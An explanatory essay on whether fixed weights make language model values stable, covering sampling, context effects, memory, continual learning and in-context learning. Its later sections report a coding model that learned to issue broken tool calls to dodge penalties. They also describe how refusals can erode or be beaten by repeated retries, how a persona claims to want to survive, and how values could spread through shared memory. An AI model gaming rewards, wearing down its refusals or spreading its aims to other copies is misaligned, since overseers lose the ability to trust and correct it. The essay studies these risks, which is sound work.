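# Fixed Weights, Changing Context and the Stability of Language Model Dispositions

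## Weights, context and dispositions

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Developers set its internal numbers during training and normally don't change them afterward, so the model is numerically identical from one day to the next. Its answers still vary a great deal because they depend on the text it receives. Some people conclude from these facts that a model's values are steadier than any person's, while others conclude that it has no stable values at all. They disagree partly about the evidence and partly about what "stable" and "value" mean.

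### How a model produces an answer

A model reads and writes in tokens, which can be whole words, parts of words or single characters. For Claude, Anthropic's family of models, a token covers roughly 3.5 English characters, according to Anthropic's *Glossary*. A neural network processes the tokens. It consists of many layers of simple units joined by connections, and the strengths of those connections are the weights. *What are Weights?*, a glossary entry from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, describes a trained model as essentially one specific configuration of billions of weights.

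The network turns each token of a text into a list of numbers, and each layer uses its weights to compute new lists from the old ones. These numbers, called activations, exist only while the model processes the text, and a different text produces different activations. A mechanism called attention lets the computation at one token use information from other tokens, so the numbers for the word "it" can carry information about the noun it stands for.

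The context is all the text that a model receives before it produces its next token. It usually opens with a system prompt, hidden text that sets the tone, role and limits for the whole conversation, as a University of Virginia guide explains. After that come the user's messages, any documents, and the model's own earlier output, including the reasoning that many current models write out before they answer. Anthropic likens the context window, the text a model can refer to, to working memory. The comparison fits in at least one respect, because nothing in the window outlasts the conversation unless other software saves the text and feeds it in again.

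At the end of each pass the network gives every possible next token a score. A formula converts the scores into probabilities, and the program then draws one token at random in proportion to them. This draw is called sampling. If $z_i$ is the score of token $i$, its probability is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

where $T$ is the temperature, a setting that whoever runs the model can choose. Suppose the answer must be A or B, and A's score is higher by 1. At temperature 1 the model answers A about 73% of the time. At 0.5 it answers A 88% of the time, and at 0.1 it answers B about once in 22,000 tries. Neither the weights nor the context differ between these cases. A tester who works at low temperature would report a model of firm opinions, and a tester who works at temperature 1 would report one that wavers, so consistency under repeated asking is partly a fact about a dial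 outside the model.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 independent experts, describes the two stages of training that produce a model's weights. In pretraining, the developer feeds the network large amounts of text and adjusts the weights to reduce errors in its predictions. The resulting base model can continue almost any document in almost any voice, but it is not inherently good at answering questions or following instructions. Post-training turns it into an assistant with a certain character. Developers train it on examples of the behaviour they want and use reinforcement learning to reward desirable outputs (often those that human raters prefer) and penalise undesirable ones. Both stages change the weights, but using the finished model, which engineers call inference, normally does not.

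The same survey distinguishes a model from a system. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a product that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and content processing. Some systems also have filters that block harmful inputs or outputs. A refusal may therefore come from a filter rather than the model's weights, which matters to anyone studying what the model tends to do.

### One question in two conversations

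Suppose a user opens a new conversation and asks a model which is worse: (A) a government that lies to prevent a panic, or (B) the panic that the truth would have caused. The model picks A. Another user asks the same model to write a video blog script that has to choose between the same two options, and the model picks B. The weights were identical in both conversations, but the contexts differed, so the activations differed, and the scores for "A" and "B" probably did too. Sampling alone could also have produced the different answers. Two answers are too few to distinguish these explanations, so one would have to ask many times in each setting and compare the proportions.

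In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) tested five models on more than 1.2 million choices between pairs of options. They presented each question either on its own or within one of four tasks: a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a vlog script. A line at the top named the task, and a line after the options instructed the model to reason within it, using up to 768 tokens, before choosing A or B. In one experiment, the models compared 15 countries on six traits, from "better vibes" to life expectancy, with 20 repeats per setting to separate real shifts from noise. Switching between settings changed the choices significantly in 37% of the 300 comparisons. A view about which country has better vibes is arguably not a value, but the other experiment tested values more directly by asking for preferences among 50 outcomes, including lives saved. The broad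 ordering across categories held, but the implied exchange rates (how many lives in one region equal one life in another) changed by a median factor of 2.47.

### What it takes to have a value

In philosophy, a disposition is a property that concerns what a thing would do. A fragile glass is disposed to shatter when struck, and it is fragile even if nobody ever strikes it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) gives the simplest analysis, which is that an object is disposed to do M in condition C if and only if it would do M if C were the case. In this example, C is the stimulus (the blow) and M is the manifestation (the shattering). The analysis has well-known trouble with cases where something interferes, such as when packing material protects a fragile glass. Dispositions also come in degrees, since one glass can be more fragile than another, and this suits language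 models. A model that is disposed to refuse a certain request would refuse with some probability, such as 0.6 or 0.999, given a context containing the request.

Triggering a disposition is different from changing it. In *Finkish Dispositions*, David Lewis points out that dispositions come and go, and that people can cause this. For example, glass-blowers anneal a new joint to make it less fragile, and annoyances can make a man irascible. Striking the glass only triggers the fragility it already has. Training a model is like annealing, since it alters the weights and therefore what the model would do across a huge range of contexts. A prompt seems more like striking the glass. A long conversation might also only trigger existing dispositions, or it might change them, as a run of annoyances changes the man. Which it does depends on whether the disposition belongs to the weights or to something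 shorter-lived, such as the conversation-bound "virtual entities" that Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, takes to be what users address.

Beliefs, desires and values are more complicated than fragility, but one popular family of theories also treats them as dispositions. In *AI Wellbeing*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) describe dispositionalism as the view that to believe or desire something is to have a suitable set of dispositions across many actual and possible circumstances. They cite Robert Stalnaker's version, on which to desire an outcome is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to bring it about if one's beliefs were true. The condition about beliefs matters because a model that recommends a harmful drug may be indifferent to the patient, or it may have false beliefs about the drug. Interpretationism, a related view, holds that a system has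 beliefs and desires when treating it as a rational agent with those beliefs and desires predicts its behaviour well enough. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini note that on both views, what matters is how the system is disposed to act, including verbally, over a range of possible situations.

Some philosophers think belief involves more than dispositions to behave. Wide dispositionalists also include dispositions to have conscious experiences. On Eric Schwitzgebel's version, a system without experience could be at most a borderline believer. Representationalists, who may be the majority among philosophers of mind, require the right kind of internal structure. But behaviour matters on most of these accounts. Goldstein and Levinstein, who also examine internal representations, treat robust dispositions to act as a necessary part of having beliefs and desires.

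On the dispositional account, a model values honesty if it would tell the truth when a lie would please the user, admit its own mistakes, advise others against deceit, mark down a misleading essay, and act similarly in many other cases, most of which will never occur. Its answer to "do you value honesty?" is only one of these cases. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) takes this approach to belief. It treats the response to any one prompt as a good or bad measurement of a latent belief, not as the belief itself. The probabilities that models stated in words were fairly good measurements, especially in highly capable models. There is reason for more caution with values, because *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) cites several studies in which the values that models stated diverged from the ones their choices revealed. A model that praises honesty and then deceives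 in a simulated negotiation does have a disposition to praise honesty, but that is a small part of the pattern of dispositions that makes up valuing honesty.

A stable disposition can produce different behavior in different contexts. An honest novelist, for example, can write convincing liars. *Stick to your Role!* (2024), an early study of 21 now-outdated models, used a test in which the values a model expresses should change when someone tells it to play a character, but not because the conversation was about an unrelated topic. Variation is evidence against a model holding a value only when the value itself gives no reason for the variation.

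### The two claims

The case for exceptional stability starts from what causes human values to change. *AGI and Lock-in*, an essay on whether advanced AI could hold an institution's goals fixed for very long periods, lists hunger and other biological conditions, ageing, social pressure, new information and new arguments. Several of these do not affect a deployed model. It does not age or go hungry, and conversations do not change its weights, so it can face the same question a million times and come to it fresh each time, which no human could do. Anyone who has the file can copy it exactly, error-correcting codes can protect the copies, and an operator can return to an earlier version at will. The essay is about artificial general intelligence, meaning future systems with something like the full range of human cognitive abilities, but its points about copying and resetting already apply to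 present models. Behavioural evidence also supports the case for stability. Trhlik and colleagues, who dispute the conclusion, describe work by Mazeika and colleagues that collected choices among 500 outcomes from 23 models and fitted a scale of preferences to each model. The scales were coherent, more so in larger models, and they held up when the questions were translated into seven languages, rephrased or given different option labels.

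The opposing case rests on how models behave. A person who agreed with whoever spoke last would seem to have no convictions, even if his brain were healthy and unchanging, and a model that expresses one set of values in a news article and another in a vlog script seems much the same. Stanford HAI's *Can AI Hold Consistent Values?* reports tests in which models were fairly consistent on women's rights and much less so on abortion. Moore, one of the researchers, concluded that "we shouldn't be ascribing these kinds of values to them". *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) found that GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 gave widely varying answers when repeatedly given a subjective task, predicting the emoji in a tweet, even at settings meant to keep randomness low, while their answers in mathematics held steady. This is weak evidence about values, and both models are now old. Trhlik and colleagues offer a reason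 to expect such results. Pretraining draws on sources with very different outlooks, and post-training, on their reading of earlier research, mostly changes style and leaves those outlooks in place. The context then selects among them, so what looked like the model's values was the outlook selected in one setting.

### What "stable" can mean

Both sides can cite the same literature. The review *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025) reports that models tend to favour universalism and benevolence over power and achievement, but also that they display different values when a prompt describes a different profile. These findings need not conflict, because "stable" has at least three meanings.

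It may refer to *the function from context to output*. Write $P_w(y \mid c)$ for the probability that a model with weights $w$ produces output $y$ in context $c$ at a given temperature. If $w$ does not change, neither does this function, apart from small numerical differences between machines, so the same context will produce the same distribution of outputs next year. This is a real property that no human has, but it is a weak one because it does not restrict what the function can be. A model would have this property even if it endorsed kindness when the prompt had an even number of words and cruelty otherwise.

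"Stable" may instead refer to *the default behaviour*, meaning what the model does across ordinary contexts, when nothing in them prompts it to take on another character. The default is stable if the answers cluster, so that a user who knows how the model handled a hundred everyday requests can predict how it will handle the next. It is hard to say which contexts are ordinary. Trhlik and colleagues found that even a bare question, with no surrounding text, skews the answers. All five models ranked richer "Global North" countries higher in that setting than they did on average across settings, and all five ranked them lower than average in the vlog script.

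Stability may also refer to *behaviour under disturbance*, meaning how far something in the context moves the model from its default, and how strong the disturbance must be to do so. The disturbance may be a rewording, fifty turns of argument, an instruction to play a villain, or a jailbreak (an input designed to make a model do what it was trained to refuse). This kind of stability is a matter of degree and varies with the disturbance. In the experiments with articles and vlogs, the task around a question affected the answers far more than paraphrase or temperature did, so the same model can look stable or unstable depending on whether a tester rewords the question or changes the task.

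Fixed weights guarantee that the function is stable. By themselves they imply nothing about the stability of the default or of behaviour under disturbance, so an argument from fixed weights to values steadier than a human's needs a further premise about what the function is like. Sensitivity to context cannot show that the function is unstable, because a fixed function can give different outputs for different inputs. It is evidence about behaviour under disturbance, and about the default only if answers also vary widely across ordinary contexts. Separating these kinds of stability also resolves an apparent conflict between findings about scale. Mazeika and colleagues found that preferences became more coherent as models grew, whereas Trhlik and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.6, a frontier model, was the most sensitive to context (33 of 60 comparisons) and the small Llama-3.1-8B the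 least (15 of 60). A more capable model may well have more coherent preferences within any one setting and also distinguish more sharply between settings.

A comparison with people also has to specify which sense of stability is meant. A human brain changes with every experience, while a model's weights stay fixed, so the model's function is more stable. But that tells us little about whose values are steadier. Either a person or a model could be more stable in their default dispositions or in their response to disturbance, and which one is more stable has to be measured.

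## The argument from fixed weights, and where weights do change

The case for exceptional stability rests on an argument that runs roughly like this:

1. Given weights $w$ and a context $c$, a model computes one probability distribution over outputs, $P_w(y \mid c)$.
2. Using the model does not change $w$.
3. So the same context will produce the same distribution next year as it does today.
4. People do change over a year. They age, tire, forget and learn from whoever they talk to, and sometimes their values shift as a result.
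5. So a model's values are more stable than a person's.

The claim about next year follows, but it concerns only the function from context to output. The conclusion about values needs further support, partly because the argument doesn't establish which contexts the model will receive.

The whole argument rarely appears in print. *AGI and Lock-in* comes close, but its subject is institutions built on future AI. Most people who depend on unchanging weights assume them without argument. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) makes the assumption explicit for safety testing. A government institute's report on a developer's model describes what users will get only because the developer releases the same model that the institute tested. Samuel Knoche's *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* (2026) makes much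 the same point about alignment work, the attempt to make a model's behaviour match what its developers intend. Developers train the model to shape its behaviour and testers look for failures before release, and both assume that the model won't change afterward.

The part of the argument that holds is useful for investigating and auditing models. An investigator who has the weights and a log of the conversation can rerun the exact context that led to a harmful answer as often as needed to estimate how frequently it produces that answer. Nobody can return a human employee to the state she was in when she made a mistake. Auditors can also question a model without changing it. A person who fills in a values questionnaire twice may remember her first answers, or the questions may have made her think, but neither can happen to a model that retains nothing between conversations. *How might continual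 learning affect safety and alignment?* (2026), an essay from a series on language model agents, points out that automated tools such as Petri already put models through thousands of scenarios.

### The same weights in a different mix of contexts

Suppose a model refuses a certain type of request 98% of the time in setting A, say an ordinary chat, and 40% of the time in setting B, say a long coding task. If 90% of these requests come from chats and 10% from coding tasks, the overall refusal rate is

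$$0.9 \times 0.98 + 0.1 \times 0.40 = 0.922.$$

A year later the coding product has taken off, and the requests divide evenly between the two settings. Now the rate is

$$0.5 \times 0.98 + 0.5 \times 0.40 = 0.69.$$

The refusal rate has fallen by 23 percentage points, although the weights have not changed. In general, if $\pi_s$ is the share of requests that come from setting $s$, and $r_s$ is the refusal rate there, the overall rate is $R = \sum_s \pi_s r_s$. Fixed weights keep each $r_s$ constant, at least as long as the kinds of context within each setting stay the same, but they have no influence on the shares $\pi_s$.

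A change in the mix of requests can also hide a change in the model from anyone who tracks only the overall refusal rate. Suppose an update lowers the refusal rate in chats from 98% to 95%, while chats grow from 90% to 95% of requests. The overall rate is then $0.95 \times 0.95 + 0.05 \times 0.40 = 0.9225$, almost the same as before.

Demographers face this problem when they compare death rates in a country with a young population and one with an old population. They solve it by applying each country's death rate at every age to one standard population. A developer could likewise report refusal rates for each setting, or apply them to a standard mix of requests. This only works for settings that somebody has measured, so if customers start using a model in a new way after testing, there is no $r_s$ for that use.

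Users shape the mix of contexts by looking for ones that get them what they want and passing them on. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* cites Adele Lopez's account of "spiral personas", characters that some chatbots take on and that tend to persuade users to bring them up in many more chats. These users share "seed prompts" that help other people call up the same persona, and they post text online that defines it. Each time someone pastes in a seed prompt, the persona becomes a slightly larger part of what the model does, even though the weights haven't changed.

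Even within one setting, a model seldom receives the same context a year later. Many system prompts include the date, and search results and documents change. The world that the answers are about changes too. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative gives the example of a coding model trained in January, whose training data doesn't cover a software library released in March. A model that reliably recommends the legal option may also recommend an illegal one after the law changes, if nothing in its context mentions the change. Whether its disposition has stayed the same then depends on whether we describe it as recommending that particular option or as recommending whatever is legal.

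### Identical inputs, different outputs

The argument shows only that the distribution of answers stays the same, so individual answers can still differ. A 98% refusal rate means the model complies about once in fifty tries. Someone who starts a new conversation for each try has a better than even chance of success within 35 tries, since $0.98^{35} \approx 0.49$. In the setting with a 40% refusal rate, two tries give an 84% chance. A human clerk would notice the repeated requests, but a model without memory handles each one as if it were the first, unless software outside the model keeps count. This lack of memory prevents users from wearing a model down over weeks, but it also allows retrying to work.

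Developers can remove this randomness by setting the temperature to zero, so that the program always takes the highest-scoring token, but the output still won't be perfectly repeatable. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of the additions can change the total. A machine that keeps three significant digits computes 100 + 0.4 as 100, and adding another 0.4 leaves the total at 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, then 100.8, which it rounds to 101. Real hardware keeps more digits, but a large model performs billions of additions for every token. To save money, servers process requests from many users together in a batch, and the size of the batch can change the order of the additions. A token's score can therefore depend slightly on how busy the server is. If two tokens are nearly tied, that difference may decide which one the model produces. Two runs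 of the same prompt can then diverge completely, because each token becomes part of the context for the tokens that follow.

For questions about values, this effect is probably tiny. Suppose rounding raises A's score by 0.001 relative to B's. At temperature 1, a model that was evenly split between them would now choose A 50.025% of the time. A tester who asks each question once at temperature zero might see an answer flip and take it for wavering, but one who samples many answers and compares proportions would see no difference.

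### New versions under an old name

Developers normally change weights between versions, not during conversations. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative describes the usual cycle, in which a company collects feedback, trains a new version on it, evaluates that version and releases it. Someone who uses an assistant for five years is therefore using a series of models under one name. The argument from fixed weights applies within each version and gives no reason to expect the next one to have the same values.

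Ordinary users mostly don't know when one version of a model replaces another. Researchers can know which version they are testing if they request it by a dated name, such as GPT-4-0613. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative complains that companies disclose little about how often they update their models. A product that combines several models can also route different requests to different ones, so an assistant that seems to change its mind may be two models with different dispositions. The product's refusal rate is then an average over its models, weighted by traffic, and a company that sends more traffic to a cheaper model changes the average without changing either model. A new system prompt can also change the refusal rate without changing a model. Editing the system prompt is the common remedy when an agent misbehaves after release, according to *How might continual learning affect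 safety and alignment?*.

A developer cannot easily protect a model's values while updating everything else, because post-training writes those values into the same weights that hold the model's knowledge and skills. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative notes that no barrier separates the two. Training a model on a new skill may therefore overwrite part of what made it safe. Customers who fine-tune a model (train it further on a smaller set of examples) run the same risk, as does anyone who downloads a model with openly available weights. Even narrow fine-tuning sometimes changes behaviour far outside its subject. *Hair-Trigger Alignment*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, showed that passing tests of a model's visible responses cannot guarantee that the model will stay aligned after an update.

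### Memory that leaves the weights alone

An assistant can also carry information from one conversation to the next without any change in its weights. OpenAI launched a memory feature for ChatGPT in April 2024, according to the technology news site Thurrott. At first it stored facts that users asked it to remember. A year later ChatGPT could draw on all of a user's past chats. The 2026 version writes a summary of each user, revises it in the background and lets the user edit it. It went first to paying subscribers in the United States, with free users to follow, according to Android Authority's *ChatGPT is getting better at remembering everything about you* (2026). OpenAI judges the feature by whether ChatGPT carries useful information forward, respects preferences such as a vegetarian diet, and recognizes when a planned event, such as a party next Saturday, has passed.

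Knoche reports that such features are now standard in both ChatGPT and Claude, and that they insert a profile of the user into the context window when a conversation begins. In 2025 some people wondered whether ChatGPT was instead fine-tuning a separate copy of the model for each user. In the comments on Herd's *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment* (2025), the writer Gwern concluded that it was not, because ChatGPT either knew a detail from an earlier session or didn't know it at all, whereas fine-tuning should produce a hazy recall of many sessions at once. Another commenter, Sheikh Abdur Raheem Ali, argued that personal weights would tie each user's requests to particular machines, which would be wasteful for a large service. Both were inferring from the outside, but their conclusions fit well with a summary that users can edit by hand.

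Let $m_t$ be the stored memory at time $t$ and $q$ the user's question. The answer comes from $P_w(y \mid m_t, q)$, and the conversation helps to produce the next memory, $m_{t+1}$. Past conversations can therefore affect the system's later answers even though the function $P_w$ stays the same. If a user asks $q$ today and again next year, the model receives two different contexts, so its fixed weights don't guarantee the same distribution over answers.

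Coding agents, models that write and run software over many steps, have a simpler kind of memory. They load instruction files such as CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md at the start of each session. When a long task nearly fills the context window, they compress hours of work into a summary of a few thousand tokens and continue from it. If an agent once wrote "the tests are slow, skip them" into an instruction file, every later session that loaded the file would start with that advice.

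Someone who finds a harmful document in a memory store can at least delete it. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative contrasts this with learning in the weights, where nobody yet knows how to remove a harmful pattern reliably.

### Models that learn from their users

According to Knoche, no frontier model at the start of 2026 updated its weights based on the conversations it was having. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative also thought that continual learning, in which a model keeps updating from new observations, was still fairly far off for such models.

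According to Daily Dose of Data Science, Cursor, which makes AI coding software, described in March 2026 what it calls real-time reinforcement learning for its coding model, Composer. Cursor turns users' interactions with Composer into a training signal and uses it to adjust the weights. It can release a new checkpoint (a saved version of the weights) every five hours, or about 1,750 times a year. Each checkpoint has fixed weights while it runs, so Composer doesn't change in the middle of a reply. But the claim that deployed models don't learn from their users is hard to maintain for Composer, since its weights can be updated from their interactions several times a day.

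daily.dev, which summarises posts for programmers, reports that the training led users to keep Composer 1.5's edits 2.28% more often and send 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages. Composer also learned to issue broken tool calls (requests to run a program), because these let it avoid negative rewards, and to ask unnecessary clarifying questions, presumably because it could not be penalised for edits it had not made. These behaviours are far from a change in moral values, but they are new dispositions that came from live use, and Cursor did not intend them.

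The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative explains how the same kind of learning could weaken refusals without anyone attacking the model. When a coding assistant refuses to help with a security exploit, some users reply, often truthfully, that they are security professionals. A model that learns from user satisfaction would pick up the pattern that people who push back are usually legitimate and would refuse less often.

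The steps might be too small to notice. Suppose that each checkpoint's refusal rate is 0.1% lower, in relative terms, than the previous one's. After 350 checkpoints, a refusal rate of 98% would fall to 69%, which would take 73 days at one checkpoint every five hours. The changing mix of chats and coding tasks also produced a rate of 69%, but here the model itself has changed. A tester would need roughly 150,000 test requests per version to detect the change from one checkpoint to the next, but only a few dozen to detect the change from the original checkpoint to the latest.

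Other research would remove the distinction between learning and use. Knoche singles out Titans, a design from Google Research in which a separate memory network adjusts its own weights while the model is reading, with larger adjustments for material that its current weights predict badly. The largest Titans model in the original experiments had 760 million weights, which is very small by current standards. Cost is an obstacle to larger models. Servers are efficient because they run many users' requests through one set of weights together, which becomes difficult if every user has a separate set.

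The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) describes an experiment, made public in November 2026, in which researchers at the University of Illinois and five other US universities switched off a model's training tools and let it edit its own 27 billion weights directly. The best edit raised its accuracy on 490 unseen maths problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. The model withdrew its edit in five of eight sessions, and no independent group had replicated the work. The article also mentions a demonstration from earlier that month, in which GPT-6 Astra edited 0.016% of a small model's weights and the small model's score on a maths test rose from 7.9% to 48.1%.

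None of this involves values or a deployed product. But the second demonstration is relevant to a proposal from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, which suggests that regulators could require a learning model to stay within some measurable distance of the version that passed its evaluation. If changing one weight in about 6,000 can have such a large effect on what a model does, counting changed weights is a poor way to measure that distance. A useful limit would have to apply to behaviour, and regulators would again face the problem of choosing the contexts in which to measure it.

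### How values might change

Herd thinks memory alone could change a model's effective values, because a model's beliefs determine how it applies its values. A child who learns that meat comes from killing animals may become a vegetarian. Similarly, an agent trained to be helpful, harmless and honest toward people might conclude that "people" includes some animals or AI systems, and store that conclusion in memory. It would then apply those values very differently.

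One could object that the agent's values haven't changed in this case. Evidence can't refute a value, because a value isn't a claim about the world. An agent that revises its view of who counts as a person may still be acting on its original value. On Stalnaker's account of desire, the agent's desire could well be the same before and after the revision.

The objection may be correct, but it is little help to someone who relied on the old behaviour, and Herd claims only that new beliefs change goals and values "functionally".

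Knoche raises a related worry about learning in the weights. Training attaches behaviours to the categories a model currently uses, including what counts as deception or harm. If later learning changes those categories, the model may not refuse a request it used to refuse reliably, because it now represents that request as something else.

Herd admits that he has little evidence that any of this happens. He mentions reports of "Nova", a persona that claims to be self-aware and to want to survive. People have speculated that it appears mainly in ChatGPT because of the memory feature. He also mentions reports that models left to talk to one another at length end up making radical statements. He had not tried to reproduce either finding. He proposes that researchers could use existing tools to give an agent a memory system, let it form new beliefs in a text-based virtual environment and test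 whether its behaviour changes.

*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* describes three pathways to value change and does not claim that the list is complete. In one of them, a model that learns on the job learns from whatever the job rewards, whereas during post-training a developer can leave out tasks that reward bad behaviour. The essay compares this with people who bill by the hour and become less honest about how they spend their time. Composer's broken tool calls look like a mild case of the same problem. As a remedy, the essay suggests regularly repeating a small amount of character training, perhaps every day, before the model goes back to work.

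Another pathway is what Richard Ngo calls value systematization, in which an agent comes to see its existing values as special cases of simpler and broader ones, as when someone moves from ordinary moral intuitions to utilitarianism. A model whose goals of helpfulness and honesty keep conflicting might permanently rank one above the other. Or a model that values conscious welfare might come to believe that consciousness, as people usually understand it, does not exist. It might then keep valuing the intuitive notion, move its concern to something else, or conclude that nothing matters.

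This pathway depends on models reflecting on their most general goals, and according to the essay, several researchers disagree with its view of what triggers the process. An agent has to question its subgoals to plan well, but it could do that without asking whether the task is worth doing. Some developers, however, want models to reflect. In Claude's constitution, which describes the character Anthropic wants Claude to have, Anthropic says it hopes Claude will endorse its core values after careful reflection. The results of any such reflection disappear when the conversation ends unless the model has memory, in which case one unusual conversation can affect all the later ones.

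The remaining pathway is the spread of values between copies of a model that share a memory. Claude Code agents working on one task can already read the same CLAUDE.md file. The essay summarises Alex Mallen's argument that shared memory favours some values over others. A copy that wants long-term influence has a motive that other copies lack to leave notes that will give later copies the same aims. Such values could therefore become common even if they arose rarely.

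Alignment drift is a common name for the idea that a system that behaves as intended at release may stop doing so through use. Agents that work in a shared codebase leave text there for other agents to read, so a system can retain things that its model does not. The argument that a model with fixed weights cannot drift because it retains nothing therefore doesn't cover the whole system. Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment* expects the danger to grow as AI systems become more capable and companies give them more ways to retain information, such as persistent memory or access to material from across the company. When the paper appeared, only Anthropic's risk report for Claude Mythos had explicitly discussed this danger for a particular model. Redwood found no comparable discussion in the documents accompanying Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.1,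 xAI's Grok 4.1 or OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

A commenter on Herd's essay, plex, predicted that most of today's alignment work would fail once systems can learn. Herd replied that a learning agent still has a language model at its core, so training that model well remains important, though it probably isn't enough. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* argues that how much of the work survives depends on how far updates can take a system from the version the developer tested, and on whether people can read those updates. Text memories do well on both counts, since a monitor can search them for worrying changes and an operator can wipe them. They even give overseers something to inspect that a model without memory doesn't have. But text is easy to copy, so a persona stored in a few files could spread without anyone moving the weights.

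Weight updates that are both unlimited and unreadable would be much riskier. According to the essay, companies are somewhat unlikely to release such systems to the public, and could plausibly use them mostly internally and release snapshots as often as they could test them. Most users would then still be talking to a model with fixed weights, and the argument from fixed weights would apply to each snapshot until the next one replaced it.

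## How context changes what fixed weights produce

One line in a system prompt can make a polite assistant talk like a pirate, even though the model's weights stay fixed. In the next conversation on the same server, without that line, the assistant is polite again.

### From earlier text to the next token

Suppose the system prompt is "Talk like a pirate" and the user asks "How are you?" To choose the first token of the reply, the network runs its computation on the last token of the text so far. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) describes how the layers are arranged in blocks and how each layer adds its result to the token's vector (its list of numbers). Researchers call this running total the residual stream, and the network computes the scores for the next token from the stream's final state.

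Each block has an attention layer followed by a small neural network called a multi-layer perceptron (MLP). The MLP processes one token's vector at a time, so earlier text can affect the current token's vector only through attention.

When the network processed the word "pirate" a moment earlier, each attention head (one of several units that work side by side in the layer) computed two further vectors from it, a key and a value. The key works like an entry in an index, and the value holds the information that later tokens can retrieve. The server stores both for every token in what engineers call the KV cache. For the present token, the head computes a query and compares it with all the keys. If $q$ is the query, $k_i$ and $v_i$ are the key and value of token $i$, and $d$ is the length of the key, then the head's output is

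$$\sum_i \alpha_i v_i, \qquad \alpha_i = \frac{e^{q \cdot k_i/\sqrt{d}}}{\sum_j e^{q \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d}}}.$$

The shares $\alpha_i$ add up to 1. With only two tokens, if the exponent for "pirate" were higher by 2, the head would take 88% of its output from "pirate". With a thousand other tokens at the lower exponent, that share would fall to 0.7%. This may be one reason why an instruction can lose influence as a conversation grows, although a trained head can compensate with larger differences between exponents.

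The matrices that produce queries, keys and values are fixed weights. The shares $\alpha_i$ are activations, but they work much like weights, as multipliers that determine how strongly one number affects another. A transformer with fixed weights therefore has some connections whose strengths depend on its input.

In the later layers, the stored vectors for a token also contain information from earlier tokens and from the weights. Beckmann and Butlin give the example of "Michael Jordan plays". One head brings information about "Michael" to the position of "Jordan", where the MLP layers combine the two names and retrieve the associated sport from the weights. Another head carries the result to "plays", and the network predicts "basketball".

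In Llama 3 70B, a model from 2024, Beckmann and Butlin count 64,000 separate links from the first hundred tokens to the next one. Each link carries 128 numbers, which makes about eight million numbers from perhaps 75 words of text. They use this count to argue that the steps of a conversation are connected much more richly than the transcript alone would provide. However, the cache doesn't give an auditor who has the weights and the full transcript any more information for predicting what the model will do, because the same keys and values can be recomputed from the transcript, apart from rounding.

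### Context as a temporary change of weights

Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025) found in *Learning without training* that, in a single block, adding a context has exactly the same effect on a token as leaving the context out and changing one of the weight matrices.

The simplest case is a block in which the attention output goes into the MLP and nowhere else. Let $A(C,x)$ be the attention output for token $x$ with context $C$, and $A(x)$ the output when $x$ stands alone. The MLP starts by multiplying its input by a weight matrix $W$, so with the context it computes $W A(C,x)$. The task is to find a change $\Delta W$ that gives the same result without the context:

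$$(W + \Delta W)\,A(x) = W A(C,x).$$

Subtracting $W A(x)$ from both sides leaves

$$\Delta W\, A(x) = W\big(A(C,x) - A(x)\big).$$

Many matrices satisfy this equation. The one with the smallest sum of squared entries is

$$\Delta W = \frac{W\big(A(C,x) - A(x)\big)A(x)^{\top}}{\lVert A(x)\rVert^2}.$$

We can check this by multiplying both sides by $A(x)$. Since $A(x)^{\top}A(x)$ equals $\lVert A(x)\rVert^2$, it cancels the denominator and leaves $W(A(C,x) - A(x))$, as required. The rest of the MLP then receives the same input in both cases, so the block's output is the same too. The only condition is that $A(x)$ isn't zero.

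A small example may help. Let

$$W = \begin{pmatrix}1&2\\0&1\end{pmatrix}, \quad A(x) = \begin{pmatrix}1\\1\end{pmatrix}, \quad A(C,x) = \begin{pmatrix}3\\1\end{pmatrix}.$$

With the context, the first step of the MLP gives $(5, 1)$. The context has shifted the attention output by $(2, 0)$, and the formula turns this shift into

$$\Delta W = \begin{pmatrix}1&1\\0&0\end{pmatrix}, \qquad W + \Delta W = \begin{pmatrix}2&3\\0&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

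Multiplying the new matrix by $A(x)$ gives $(5, 1)$ again.

Suppose another token's attention output without the context is $(1, -1)$. Multiplying it by $\Delta W$ gives $(0, 0)$, so the change that reproduced the context's whole effect on the first token has no effect on this one. The context presumably does affect the second token, but reproducing that effect requires a different $\Delta W$. Each $\Delta W$ is specific to one token in one context and disappears with the context, whereas training changes $W$ for every token the model processes afterwards.

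In a real transformer, the attention output also bypasses the MLP through the residual stream, and no change to $W$ can reproduce that part. Dherin and colleagues handle it by adding the shift $A(C,x) - A(x)$ to a bias, a vector of weights that the network adds at the end of the block. They then repeat this for each block, starting from the first. If the changed first block gives the same output as the original did with the context, the second block receives the same input, and so on to the top. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (Innocenti and Achour, 2025) independently extended the result to other positions in the text and to later blocks.

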